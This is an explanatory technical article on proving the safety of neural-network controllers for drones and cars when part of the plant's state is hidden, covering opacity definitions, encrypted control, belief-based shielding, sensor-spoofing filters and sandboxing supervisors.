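# Verifying the safety of learned controllers when part of the state is hidden

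## What is hidden, from whom, and what safety means here

A control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a device that steers it, called the controller. Examples are a heated room with its thermostat and a delivery drone with its flight computer. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers set by training. Such a learned controller often performs well, but it comes without a proof of what it will do. Safety verification tries to prove mathematically that the plant, steered by this controller, stays out of danger in every situation the design allows for.

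The verification task changes when part of the plant's state is hidden from somebody. A drone operator may want to hide a flight's starting point from onlookers, a manufacturer may refuse to show its design to an inspector, or a camera may fail to show how far away a wall is. These are all cases of hidden state, but a method that deals with one does little for the others.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

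Delivery drones are becoming an everyday sight: in August 2026 Amazon was extending its drone service to nearly 500 US cities, as Gunn reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (2026). The state of a drone is everything that determines its future behaviour under given inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, use a simple model in which the drone moves in a plane and its state is four numbers, a position and a velocity along each of two axes. Ten times a second the controller chooses an acceleration for each axis. With p, v and a for position, velocity and acceleration on one axis at step k, the next state is

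p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k) + 0.005 a(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 a(k)

where 0.1 is the length of a step in seconds and 0.005 is half its square. The output is the part of the state that someone can measure or see, in this model the two positions. Two drones over the same roof, one flying north and the other south, have the same output and different states.

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) write the control loop as two alternating steps. The network N reads the current state and returns a command, u(k) = N(x(k−1)). The plant P then moves to a new state determined by the current state and the command, x(k) = P(x(k−1), u(k)), and the network reads that new state. A slightly wrong command therefore affects later steps too, because it puts the plant in a state from which the network must act next, and that state may have been rare in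 training.

The unsafe set contains the states that the plant must never enter. For Zhong and colleagues' drone, a state is unsafe if, along either axis, the drone is more than 100 metres from the centre or moving faster than 3 metres per second. The drone is safe if its state stays outside the unsafe set at every step, from every permitted starting state. A photograph showing the drone well inside its area is not enough to establish that its state is outside the unsafe set, because the photograph does not show its speed.

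A drone that hovers over the depot forever is safe in this sense, though it never delivers a parcel. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call a system safe only if every run also reaches a goal set. The narrower meaning, without the goal requirement, is the natural one for a supervisor that monitors someone else's controller, because the supervisor can stop a bad command but cannot make a poor controller deliver parcels.

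### Hidden from whom

A state can be secret from an outside observer who watches the outputs and tries to infer something they do not show directly. Liu, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give as examples a van that carries cash from a bank and a patient who does not want others to know about a hospital visit. The observer knows how the vehicle moves, follows it remotely and wants to learn where it started, while the controller has access to everything.

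In a small worked example by Liu and colleagues, a model car may start from any of four corners of a grid, two of them sensitive. The observer can recognise only a parking area and a checkout queue; all other cells look alike. When the car takes the shortest route, one sensitive corner produces the same observations as a harmless corner. The other produces a sequence that no harmless corner does, so the observer can tell that the car started from a sensitive corner. They fix this by changing the route from a harmless corner until its observations match, leaving the route from the sensitive corner unchanged. The sensitive start is then hidden because a harmless run looks the same, a property that the literature calls opacity.

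For delivery drones, the hidden information is often which shop a customer ordered from. *Routing with Privacy for Drone Package Delivery Systems* (Ding, Berke and colleagues, 2022) considers observers who collect the positions that drones must broadcast. If a drone flies from one shop to its customer and then from a second shop to a second customer, the observer can match both orders with certainty. If it collects both parcels first and visits the customers in random order, the observer has a 50% chance of being right. Decoy stops also help, but they delay delivery. Visiting 99 decoy shops before one delivery would cut the observer's chance to 1%, but the customer would wait a very long time.

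The law may determine what counts as output. In the United States, *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), requires that a drone with an add-on identification module be able to broadcast its position, altitude, velocity and take-off location. The drone's controller therefore cannot hide the take-off point from anyone with a receiver. The model of Zhong and colleagues does not fit this case, because its observer sees only positions. Information that the broadcast does not reveal, such as which shop filled which order, can still stay secret.

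The state may need to be hidden from an opponent, or from a party whose help the operator needs. For example, an operator might rent computing power from a cloud service but not want the service to learn where its drones are. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) describes encrypted control, in which the sensor sends encrypted measurements, the server computes on them without decrypting anything, and the actuator (such as a motor) receives an encrypted command. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by allowing arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *Safety and Security* (2026), an experimental test of one scheme, reports that addition takes little computation under such encryption and multiplication takes a lot. The controllers in these two works are linear or polynomial formulas, which are much simpler than deep networks.

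Encryption does not prevent a dishonest cloud server from returning the wrong encrypted command. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) addresses this danger with a check on each returned command. If the check fails, the system raises an alarm and switches to a fallback.

The manufacturer wants to hide the design itself from an inspector, not only the readings from one flight. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convince a verifier that a system meets a public requirement while hiding the system's initial states and its rules for moving from state to state. The certificate, which is the mathematical evidence that the system meets the requirement, is also public. A badly chosen requirement or certificate can still reveal enough for a reader to reconstruct the system, and the paper leaves open how to avoid this. Its test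 cases are communication and scheduling protocols, which are far simpler to describe than an aircraft.

Finally, part of the state may be hidden from the controller or its supervisor. Akinwande and colleagues study an emergency-braking system whose state consists of the car's speed and its distance to a stopped obstacle. The controller must estimate the distance from a simulated camera image because it has no direct measurement, not because anyone is concealing the distance. If the controller overestimates the distance, it brakes too late, and a supervisor that relies on the same camera may make the same mistake.

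| Hidden from | What that party sees | Who has the full picture | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside observer | Outputs, such as broadcast positions; also knows how the plant moves | Controller and supervisor | The observer infers the secret, for example where the flight began |
| A server that computes the commands | Encrypted measurements | The operator's side | The server returns a false command |
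| An inspector who checks safety | The requirement, the certificate and a cryptographic proof | The manufacturer | The requirement or certificate gives the design away |
| The controller or supervisor | Sensor readings, such as camera images | Possibly nobody while the system runs | The controller misjudges the state and steers the plant into the unsafe set |

Encrypting the internal signals is not enough to hide the state from an outside observer, because the plant's motion also leaks information about it. The plant has to move in a way that reveals less. Cryptography is needed when the state must be hidden from servers or inspectors. When the state is hidden from the controller, cryptography is irrelevant, and the safety proof has to hold for every state consistent with the sensor readings.

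### Why testing does not settle it

A test flight shows what happens from one starting state, but the safety requirement covers every starting state, and even a small box of starting positions contains infinitely many. Berrang and colleagues call testing "inherently non-exhaustive". Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot give.

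The braking system illustrates the gap between testing and proof. Cai, Fan and Bak, whose 2025 work supplied the benchmark, divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each. They classed a cell as unsafe if any simulation ended in a collision, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe. Akinwande and colleagues, who later applied their own tool to the unresolved cells, report that 3,868 had neither a failed simulation nor a successful proof. If the 5,000 runs sample a cell at random and none fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the cell's failure rate is below about 6 in 10,000. That bound is useful, but a large fleet could brake 10,000 times in a day.

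Secrecy is even harder to test. A crash is visible in the run where it happens, but a recording of one run cannot show whether that run revealed its starting point. That depends on whether a run from a harmless starting point could have looked the same.

### Why proofs about networks are hard

The simplest question about a network, which leaves out the plant, is whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, the question is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can check a proposed bad input quickly, but every known method of proving that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The question is hard because each unit can be either on or off. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the network reduces to a linear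 formula and the question is easy, but there are far too many combinations of settings to check them all. One robot-navigation controller tested by Akinwande and colleagues has 128 such units, which allows up to 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

According to Schilling and Zimmermann, Katz and colleagues first gave this result, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. Their paper *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) also shows that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that it is hard for networks with only ReLU units.

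Verification becomes harder when the plant is included. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every loop of network and plant whether it will ever reach a given set of states. In their proof, the plant simply takes the network's command as its next state. The network has only three inputs and three outputs, and it carries out one step of a primitive computer each time round the loop. An algorithm that could decide whether every such loop reaches the given states could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

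These worst-case results rule out a method that works efficiently, or at all, on every system, but they do not rule out a proof about the one network on board the drone. In a vehicle benchmark with a 500-unit controller, Akinwande and colleagues made a first pass over the states the vehicle could reach and found only 7 units that might be either on or off. Size is still an obstacle, though. They also ran six tools on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, steered by a network with three layers of 64 units. Two tools did not support the controller and four gave no conclusive answer, so none could certify it over a five-second flight. The comparison covers only models that move in discrete time steps, and an inconclusive answer does not mean that the quadrotor is unsafe.

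### Verify the loop, or put the controller in a sandbox

One approach is to verify the network together with the plant it controls. Li and colleagues substitute the controller π into the plant's equations f, which gives a single function from each state to the next, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). Their software computes guaranteed bounds on this function over a box of states. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the box and recomputes the bounds on each piece. The result applies to the actual network and can cover whether the drone reaches its goal. But it holds only for that network, so retraining requires a new proof. The basic setup also assumes that the network receives the full state as input, which a camera-guided controller does not.

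Zhong and colleagues instead leave the network unverified and put it in a sandbox. A supervisor works out where each proposed command would take the plant, and lets it through only if the plant remains safe and the secret remains protected. Otherwise, a fallback controller with proven behaviour supplies the command. The guarantee does not depend on the network, so an operator can freely retrain or replace it.

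A sandbox needs a correct model of the plant, a fallback that works from every state the supervisor allows, and enough information to judge each command. The supervisor of Zhong and colleagues needs access to the whole state. It is designed to keep a secret from an outside observer, and would have to be rebuilt for a drone that cannot measure its own full state. The learned controller may also do less of the flying than intended. In their simulated quadrotor flights, the supervisor accepted 30.78% of its commands. A sandbox is the more promising choice where the network is too large to verify or changes often. Where no safe fallback exists, or where the network itself must complete the mission, there is little alternative to verifying the network.

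Either way, the work begins with a model that defines the plant's state and who sees which part of it. A mistake in this model invalidates the later results. For example, a proof that positions do not reveal the starting point is worthless if the drone also broadcasts its take-off location. The next step is to define safety and, where it matters, secrecy precisely enough to prove them or enforce them with a sandbox. The last step is to assess how much computing time the checks take and how much of the learned controller's skill they preserve.

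## Modelling the hidden state

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis for Control Systems*, model a plant with hidden state by six items, written (X, X₀, U, f, Y, h):

- X, the state set, contains every state that the model allows.
- X₀, the initial set, contains the states in which a run may begin.
- U, the input set, contains the commands that the controller may give.
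- f, the transition function, gives the next state from the present state and command: x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).
- Y, the output set, contains everything that the observer might see.
- h, the output function, gives the output that belongs to each state: y(k) = h(x(k)).

In the drone model of Zhong and colleagues, f is the pair of equations for position and velocity on each axis, and U allows accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared. The output function h returns the two positions but not the two velocities. The drone must stay within 100 metres of the centre, but X extends to 120 metres because the model has to include the states that the drone should avoid.

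Two further sets, the unsafe set and the secret set Xₛ, express the requirements. The secret set contains the states whose occupation must stay hidden from the outside observer. If only the starting point is sensitive, only the secret states inside X₀ matter.

The last element is the observation precision δ, the distance within which the observer cannot tell two outputs apart. Yin and Zamani (2019) introduced it in *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* because earlier definitions of secrecy assumed an observer with perfect instruments. Such an observer could distinguish two positions a millimetre apart, which hardly anyone watching from a distance could do. Setting δ to zero restores the assumption of perfect instruments.

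### A car with a secret starting position

The car study by Zhong and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. An observer tracks a car's position across the road to find out whether the car is on a confidential errand. The state is that position and the car's sideways velocity. The car follows the same equations as the drone on one axis, and the controller can choose a sideways acceleration of up to 4 metres per second squared in either direction.

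The car starts at rest, between 2.7 and 3.3 m. Starting positions from 2.8 to 3.2 m are secret, and δ is 0.94 m. To be safe, the car must stay between −6.5 and 7.5 m and move sideways at no more than 5 m/s. The example has a second secret, a special-purpose lane from 5.57 to 7.5 m, and the observer must not become certain that the car has entered it.

Before anyone designs a controller, the model has to pass a simple test. For every secret start, there must be a non-secret start whose output is at most δ away:

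for every x₀ in X₀ ∩ Xₛ there is an x in X₀ \ Xₛ with ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

If a secret start has no such neighbour, the first output reveals that it is secret. In the car example, the non-secret starts lie in two strips, one from 2.7 m up to but not including 2.8 m, the other from just above 3.2 m to 3.3 m. The hardest secret start to hide is the middle one, at 3.0 m. Its nearest non-secret neighbours are slightly more than 0.2 m away, while every other secret start has one within 0.2 m. The test would therefore fail only if δ were 0.2 m or less. The car passes easily, with a δ of 0.94 m. The whole initial set is only 0.6 m wide, so the observer cannot tell any two starts apart by their positions.

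Now suppose that every possible start, from 2.7 to 3.3 m, is secret. An observer who knows the model then knows, without looking at the car, that it began in a secret state. A larger δ or a better controller does not help, because there is no non-secret start at any distance. Similarly, anyone who sees a van leave a depot that only cash vans use knows that it is a cash van. To hide this, the operator would have to send ordinary vans from the same depot.

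The 2023 text contains two errors that matter to a verifier who copies its formulas into software. The first is that its start test accepts a non-secret match anywhere in X, not only in X₀. An initial set made up entirely of secret states would pass that test, because a car at 3.0 m that is already moving sideways counts as a non-secret state, although no run can begin there. The paper's own definition of secrecy does require the twin run, the non-secret run that the observer cannot tell from the real one, to begin in X₀. Yin and Zamani state the test correctly, as does the drone study. The second error is that the printed unsafe set contains only states in which the car is both off the road and too fast, whereas according to the accompanying explanation, either condition alone is unsafe.

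Passing the start test is necessary for secrecy but not sufficient. Yin and Zamani give an example with four states and one secret start. The secret start has output 0.1 and the only non-secret start has output 0.2, so at δ = 0.1 they look alike. One step later, the run from the secret start produces 0.35, and no run from the other start comes within 0.1 of that, so the secret is revealed. At δ = 0.15 it stays hidden permanently. The verdict on the same plant therefore depends on δ, the precision of the outside observer's instruments.

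### Possibilities or probabilities for the observer

A secret set requires no probabilities, so it is the natural choice when nobody knows how often each starting state occurs. The designer needs the plant's equations, the sets and δ, and can then aim for a yes-or-no guarantee that every secret run has a twin.

However, a guarantee that every run through the secret state looks the same as some run that avoids it can be weak. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two runs that look the same to an observer. One includes the secret state and has probability 0.99, and the other avoids it and has probability 0.01. An observer who always guesses "secret" is therefore right 99% of the time.

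They therefore measure secrecy by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the outputs. For a yes-or-no secret, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit, where 1 bit means the secret is as uncertain as a coin toss. The 99-to-1 case comes to about 0.08 bits. To calculate conditional entropy, the designer must know how likely each starting state is and how likely each state is to produce each observation. A high average does not rule out a rare observation that reveals the secret completely.

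### When the supervisor cannot see the state

The supervisor in the car and drone examples knows the full state. A supervisor with only imperfect sensors can instead track a bounded set of states that the plant might be in. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It assumes known limits on the sensor noise and on the error of the state estimator, the algorithm that reconstructs the state from measurements. Suppose the estimator's error is at most 1 metre and it puts the drone 98.5 metres from the centre of its area. The drone is then at most 99.5 metres out, which is still safe. If the estimate is 99.5 metres, the supervisor has to allow for the drone having already left its area.

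As long as the limits hold, this gives a worst-case rather than probabilistic guarantee for the true state. The method also needs exact equations for the plant, because van Wijk and colleagues deliberately leave out disturbances such as gusts of wind, which they treat in other work.

A trustworthy error bound can be hard to find. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a heuristic estimate instead, because the bound depends on unknown quantities. The simulations went well, but they cannot show that the estimate holds in every case.

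For a camera, a worst-case limit may be useless. A neural network that interprets images can be right nearly always and completely wrong now and then, so a limit that covers its worst error would be too wide to allow any movement. The alternative is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes with every observation. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), written (S, A, O, T, Z). S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from s to s′, and Z(o | s) is the probability that state s produces observation o. After action a and observation o, the belief b becomes

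b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

where N is the sum of the numerators over all s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The supervisor first works out where the action has probably taken the system, then gives more weight to the states that explain the observation well.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, treat T as known and estimate Z from labelled data, that is, sensor readings for which someone has recorded the true state. Because the data are finite, they obtain a range for each probability in place of a single number. Their two-state example is easy to put in terms of a car. The road ahead is either clear or blocked, and the supervisor starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that it is clear. The camera reports "clear". It does this with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the road is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when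 it is blocked. In the least favourable case, the new probability of a clear road is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

and in the most favourable case it is 27/31, or about 0.87. If the rule is to drive on only when the road is clear with a probability of at least 0.6 (a real rule would ask for far more), the supervisor must refuse. The middle of each range would have given 0.73, so a supervisor that ignored the uncertainty in the data would have let the car go.

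The resulting guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a limited time. It has a confidence level because the labelled data might by chance be misleading. The time is limited because, as *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out, many systems would eventually violate safety with probability one if they ran forever. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance each second makes a violation within two hours more than 99.9% likely.

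If a collision must have probability zero, it is enough to know which transitions are possible, without knowing how likely they are, according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). However, the resulting supervisor can be very restrictive. If the camera can mistake a blocked road for a clear one, even rarely, a report of "clear" never rules out an obstacle. Scarbro and Mangal argue that such a supervisor can be too cautious to be usable.

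Beliefs also work for continuous positions. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) tests a robot that starts at an unknown position and locates itself by bumping into walls. The designer must supply a probability distribution over starting positions and models of the noise in the motion and sensors. The guarantee is again probabilistic and covers a limited time.

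### When some measurements are false

An attacker who feeds a sensor false readings can choose any values, so noise models are of little use. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the attacker may know everything about the system but can falsify at most s sensors and cannot switch to different ones later.

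Suppose a stationary cart has two position sensors, at most one of which is corrupted. If they read 10 and 40 metres, the supervisor cannot tell which position is correct. If a third sensor also reads 10, the cart must be at 10 metres, because at least one of the two sensors reading 10 must be correct. Tan and colleagues prove a general rule for systems with at most s corrupted sensors. If the state can still be determined after removing any s sensors, the supervisor can narrow it down to a finite list. If it can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors, the supervisor can identify the true state.

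When the supervisor has a list of plausible states, it needs a command that is safe for all of them, and such a command may not exist. If one does exist, the guarantee holds in the worst case, whatever the false readings are. The designer must know the plant's equations and a correct value of s. This version also requires the uncorrupted sensors to be exact. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), which includes a drone demonstration, allows those sensors a bounded error, so each plausible state becomes a small ball of states.

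### When the owner withholds the model

An inspector may not have the model. The scheme of Berrang and colleagues, for example, hides the initial set and the transitions but not the state set. The manufacturer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The manufacturer then proves that the committed model meets the requirement, and has only a negligible chance of convincing the inspector of a false claim.

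This supports a full guarantee about every run of the committed model. It does not show that the model describes the actual machine, and the inspector cannot compare the two because the model stays secret. The scheme also needs discrete states, so a drone's continuous positions and velocities would first have to be represented by a finite set of values or by whole numbers.

### Mistakes that undo the proof

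If δ is too large, the model understates what the observer can detect. The special-purpose lane in the car example is 1.93 m wide, so a car in the middle of it is 0.965 m from either edge. With the stated δ of 0.94 m, the observer can tell from the car's position alone that it is in the lane. A designer who rounded δ up to 1 m would conclude that the car could be there undetected.

Even a correct figure for the observer's instrument can be misleading. Zhong and colleagues also describe δ as the largest error in the observer's readings, which is a different quantity. Suppose that each reading is off by at most 0.94 m, the car starts at 3.0 m and its twin starts at 3.25 m. A reading of 2.1 m would rule out the twin, because its error would be 1.15 m, but not the car. Another twin at 2.75 m would still be possible, but the definition of secrecy requires only one twin per run. The observer can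 also reduce the error by averaging repeated readings. If the car stands still for ten seconds before it sets off, an observer with ten readings a second can average 100 of them. If the errors are random and independent, this reduces the typical error tenfold, and an error of 0.09 m is too small to hide a start at 3.0 m.

Leaving an output channel out of the model can be worse, because the proof then concerns an observer who sees less than the real one. In the drone example, every non-secret start has zero velocity, while secret starts allow up to 0.85 metres per second on each axis. This difference is harmless if the observer sees only positions. If the drone also broadcasts its velocity, as the US rules on add-on identification modules require, a first message with a clearly non-zero velocity reveals a secret start. Timing can also be a channel. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier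 on hospital data and found that a psychotherapy session was indicated by a short wait, less than 6 minutes with the nurse and about 32 with the physician. Yin and Zamani suggest adding the latest command to the output when an observer can detect commands.

If the initial set X₀ is too narrow, the proof leaves out some real starts. For example, if the car sometimes parks at 3.4 m, the proof doesn't show that it is safe or keeps its secret from there. Widening X₀ is the cautious choice for safety, because the proof must then cover more starts. But it can make the secrecy result misleading, because every added non-secret start is a possible twin for a secret one. All of the car's non-secret starts lie in two strips 10 cm wide. If a kerb or a parked lorry makes those strips unusable and the observer can see this, every remaining start is secret, so the car can't hide that it started from one,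 even though the model still passes the test.

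## Stating the properties to be verified

Once the designer has a model, they have to express "safe" and "secret" as formulas that can be proved. A secrecy formula is much harder to prove because it compares runs with one another, whereas a safety formula applies to each run separately.

### Safety

In the simplest case, the plant must never enter the unsafe set, written D here. Zhong and colleagues express this as

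x(k) ∉ D for every start x(0) in X₀ and every step k ≥ 0

The controller may permit several commands in a given state, and the formula must hold whichever one the plant receives. This suits a sandbox, where the supervisor leaves the choice among harmless commands to the learned controller. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the same property is written G ¬bad, meaning the bad condition is false at every step.

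A state can be outside the unsafe set and still lead unavoidably into it. Suppose the drone is 99 metres from the centre and flying outwards at 3 metres per second. It is within both limits, but at its maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will cross the 100-metre line whatever the controller does. To prove safety, the designer therefore looks for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the plant, if suitably controlled, never leaves once inside. If this set contains every initial state and no unsafe state, the plant is safe for as long as it runs. For a drone flying outwards at 3 metres per second, the set can extend no further than 97.75 metres from the centre.

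Some rules depend on the order of events. For example, a drone may be allowed to enter the delivery zone only after it has passed a checkpoint. The same position can then be allowed in one run and a violation in another, so no set of plant states can express the rule. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses a deterministic finite automaton to describe such rules. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time and uses the symbol and its current state to determine its next state. A labelling function turns each output of the plant into a symbol.

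Three automaton states are enough for the checkpoint rule: "waiting", "cleared" and "violated". The automaton starts in "waiting". It moves to "cleared" if it reads the checkpoint symbol first, or to "violated" if it reads the delivery zone symbol first, and then stays there. It accepts any sequence that leaves it in "violated", so acceptance means that the drone has broken the rule. The method works for any rule whose violations show up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually delivers" is not such a rule, because a drone that has not delivered yet may still do so.

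The supervisor can track the automaton's state alongside the plant's. A pair of states is then unsafe if the automaton's state is "violated", so the rule can again be expressed as an ordinary unsafe set.

If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no controller can guarantee safety in every run. The requirement then becomes probabilistic:

P(the automaton accepts within H steps) ≤ η

Here η is the largest probability of a violation that the designer will tolerate. In the version by Zhong, Cao and colleagues, the bound must hold even if an opponent applies the worst possible inputs to the plant. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for plants without an opponent.

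The tolerance η covers the whole horizon of H steps. A one-minute flight with ten steps a second has 600 steps, so an η of 1% allows an average risk of about 17 in a million per step. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe set, treats the tolerated risk as a compromise between safety and functionality. With a higher tolerance, the supervisor can accept more of the untrusted controller's commands.

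### Secrecy

To state a secrecy property, the designer has to decide which moments to protect. The operator of a cash van may want to hide where the van started, whether it is at a bank now, or whether it was at one an hour ago. The literature has a separate form of opacity for each of these wishes, but they all follow one pattern:

for every run x(0), …, x(n) and every protected step k at which x(k) is in the secret set, there is a run x̂(0), …, x̂(n) such that x̂(k) is not in the secret set and h(x̂(i)) = h(x(i)) for every i from 0 to n

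Both runs begin in X₀, and the run with the hats is the twin. The forms differ only in the steps they protect.

| Form of opacity | Protected steps | What the outside observer can never know for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state | k = 0 | That the run began in a secret state |
| Current-state | k = n | That the plant is in a secret state now |
| K-step | from n − K to n | That the plant is in a secret state now, or was in one at a particular step among the last K |
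| Infinite-step | all from 0 to n | That the plant is or was in a secret state at any particular step |

K-step opacity with K = 0 is the same as current-state opacity, and infinite-step opacity implies all the other forms. In a finite system, increasing K beyond a certain point makes no difference. Balun and Masopust (2021) note in *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* that an automaton with n states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is (2ⁿ − 2)-step opaque. For example, a four-state automaton that is 14-step opaque is also infinite-step opaque.

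Liu and colleagues connect these forms to two standard problems of state estimation. Filtering estimates the present state from the outputs so far, and smoothing estimates an earlier state using later outputs as well. Current-state opacity protects against an observer who filters, while initial-state and infinite-step opacity protect against one who also smooths. Another form, pre-opacity, hides an intention from an observer who predicts, because the observer can never be certain that the plant will be in a secret state at a given future step.

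For continuous outputs such as positions, the approximate forms replace the exact equality of outputs with

‖h(x̂(i)) − h(x(i))‖ ≤ δ for every i from 0 to n

where δ is the observation precision. The twin has to stay this close at every step, and a single larger gap rules it out. Liu and colleagues point out that δ can also serve as a measure of security. If a property still holds for a smaller δ, the secret is safe from an observer with better instruments.

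### Hiding the present but not the past

For example, suppose a drone moves between a bank roof, a shop roof, a northern corridor and a southern corridor. It starts on either roof, and only the bank roof is secret. It always flies from the bank to the northern corridor and from the shop to the southern one. From either corridor, it can go to either roof. An outside observer can tell the corridors apart but not the roofs, so the possible outputs are "roof", "north" and "south".

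This system is current-state opaque. Whenever the drone is on the bank roof, it has either just started or just arrived from a corridor. In both cases, another possible run produces the same outputs and differs only in its last location, which is the shop roof.

However, the system is not initial-state opaque. A drone that starts at the bank produces "roof, north", and no run from the shop does. After the first output, the observer's estimate of the starting place contains both roofs. After the second, it contains only the bank. The estimate of the present place is then the northern corridor, which is not secret, so the observer learns the secret only by smoothing to find where the flight began, not by filtering. The system is therefore 0-step opaque but not 1-step opaque. Similarly, the four-state example by Yin and Zamani reveals its secret start at δ = 0.1 but is current-state opaque at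 the same δ.

Adding a route north from the shop would make the system infinite-step opaque. Whenever the drone visited the bank, an observer could not rule out that it was at the shop instead, whatever they observed before or after.

Initial-state opacity doesn't imply current-state opacity either. Suppose the only secret place is a hospital landing pad that the observer can recognise and where no flight begins. Initial-state opacity holds because no flight has a secret start, but current-state opacity fails because the observer sees every visit to the pad.

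Even infinite-step opacity may give less protection than an operator expects. *Reduced-Complexity Verification for K-Step and Infinite-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Li, Hadjicostis and Li, 2023) describes an automaton in which three runs produce the same outputs but visit a secret state at steps 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The observer can't tell when the secret visit took place, so infinite-step opacity holds. But every possible run includes a secret visit, so the observer knows that there was one. The strong version of K-step opacity rules this out by requiring a single run with the same outputs that avoids the secret states throughout the last K steps. An operator who wants to hide that a van went to a bank at all needs the strong version.

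### Why one run cannot establish secrecy

No single recording can prove that a system is opaque, or even that it is not. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, writes the property in the form

for every secret run s there is a non-secret run t with P(s) = P(t)

where P(s) is what the outside observer sees of s. To refute it, one needs a secret run and a proof that every non-secret run looks different. In the roof example, a recording of "roof, north" from the bank is a leak only if no flight from the shop can go north, and the recording contains no information about that.

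Recording more runs does not solve the problem, because the next secret run might have no twin. A proof has to supply a rule that produces a twin for every secret run, which is why verification methods often pair the plant with a copy of itself. Formulas in ordinary temporal logic describe one run at a time, so they cannot express this requirement. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

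For the car's secret start in the previous section, the rule is simple. The twin starts at rest at 2.75 m, which is not a secret position, and copies every acceleration of the real car, so the distance between them never changes. Secret starts lie between 2.8 and 3.2 m, so this distance is at most 0.45 m, well below the δ of 0.94 m. The start therefore stays secret whatever the controller does, as long as the observer knows how the car moves but not how the controller works. The definition by Zhong and colleagues assumes this, so it accepts any twin whose motion is physically possible for the car.

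The special-purpose lane between 5.57 and 7.5 m is more difficult, because the twin has to be outside the lane while the car is in it. (Zhong and colleagues also count a speeding car in the lane as non-secret, but that case is left aside here.) When the car is at 6.4 m, a twin to the left of the lane has to be more than 0.83 m away. The starting positions are at most 0.6 m apart, so the twin can't get far enough away by copying the car's commands and needs different ones. Once the car reaches 6.51 m, every position to the left of the lane is too far away. Just beyond 6.56 m, positions to the right of the lane come within reach, but they are off the road. The definition would accept a twin there because it doesn't require the twin to be safe, but an observer who knows that the car never leaves the road would rule that twin out.

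### When safety and secrecy conflict

Suppose flights from the bank roof always go north to avoid a crane to the south. If the drone flew south, its outputs would match those of a flight from the shop and its starting point would stay secret, but it would crash. If it flies north, it is safe, but it makes a manoeuvre that only a flight from the bank requires. If a tall building also blocks the way north from the shop, no controller can satisfy both requirements, although either is easy to satisfy alone.

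The operator then has to change something other than the controller, for example by moving the shop's take-off point so that flights from there can also go north. If the observer does not know the controller, such flights only need to be possible. If the observer does know it, some flights from the shop must actually go north, even when that route is longer.

Where both requirements can be met, one method is to design a controller for safety alone and then remove every command that would reveal the secret. Zhong and colleagues argue that this can restrict the safety controller far more than necessary, and they treat both requirements as a single design problem.

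### Weaker guarantees

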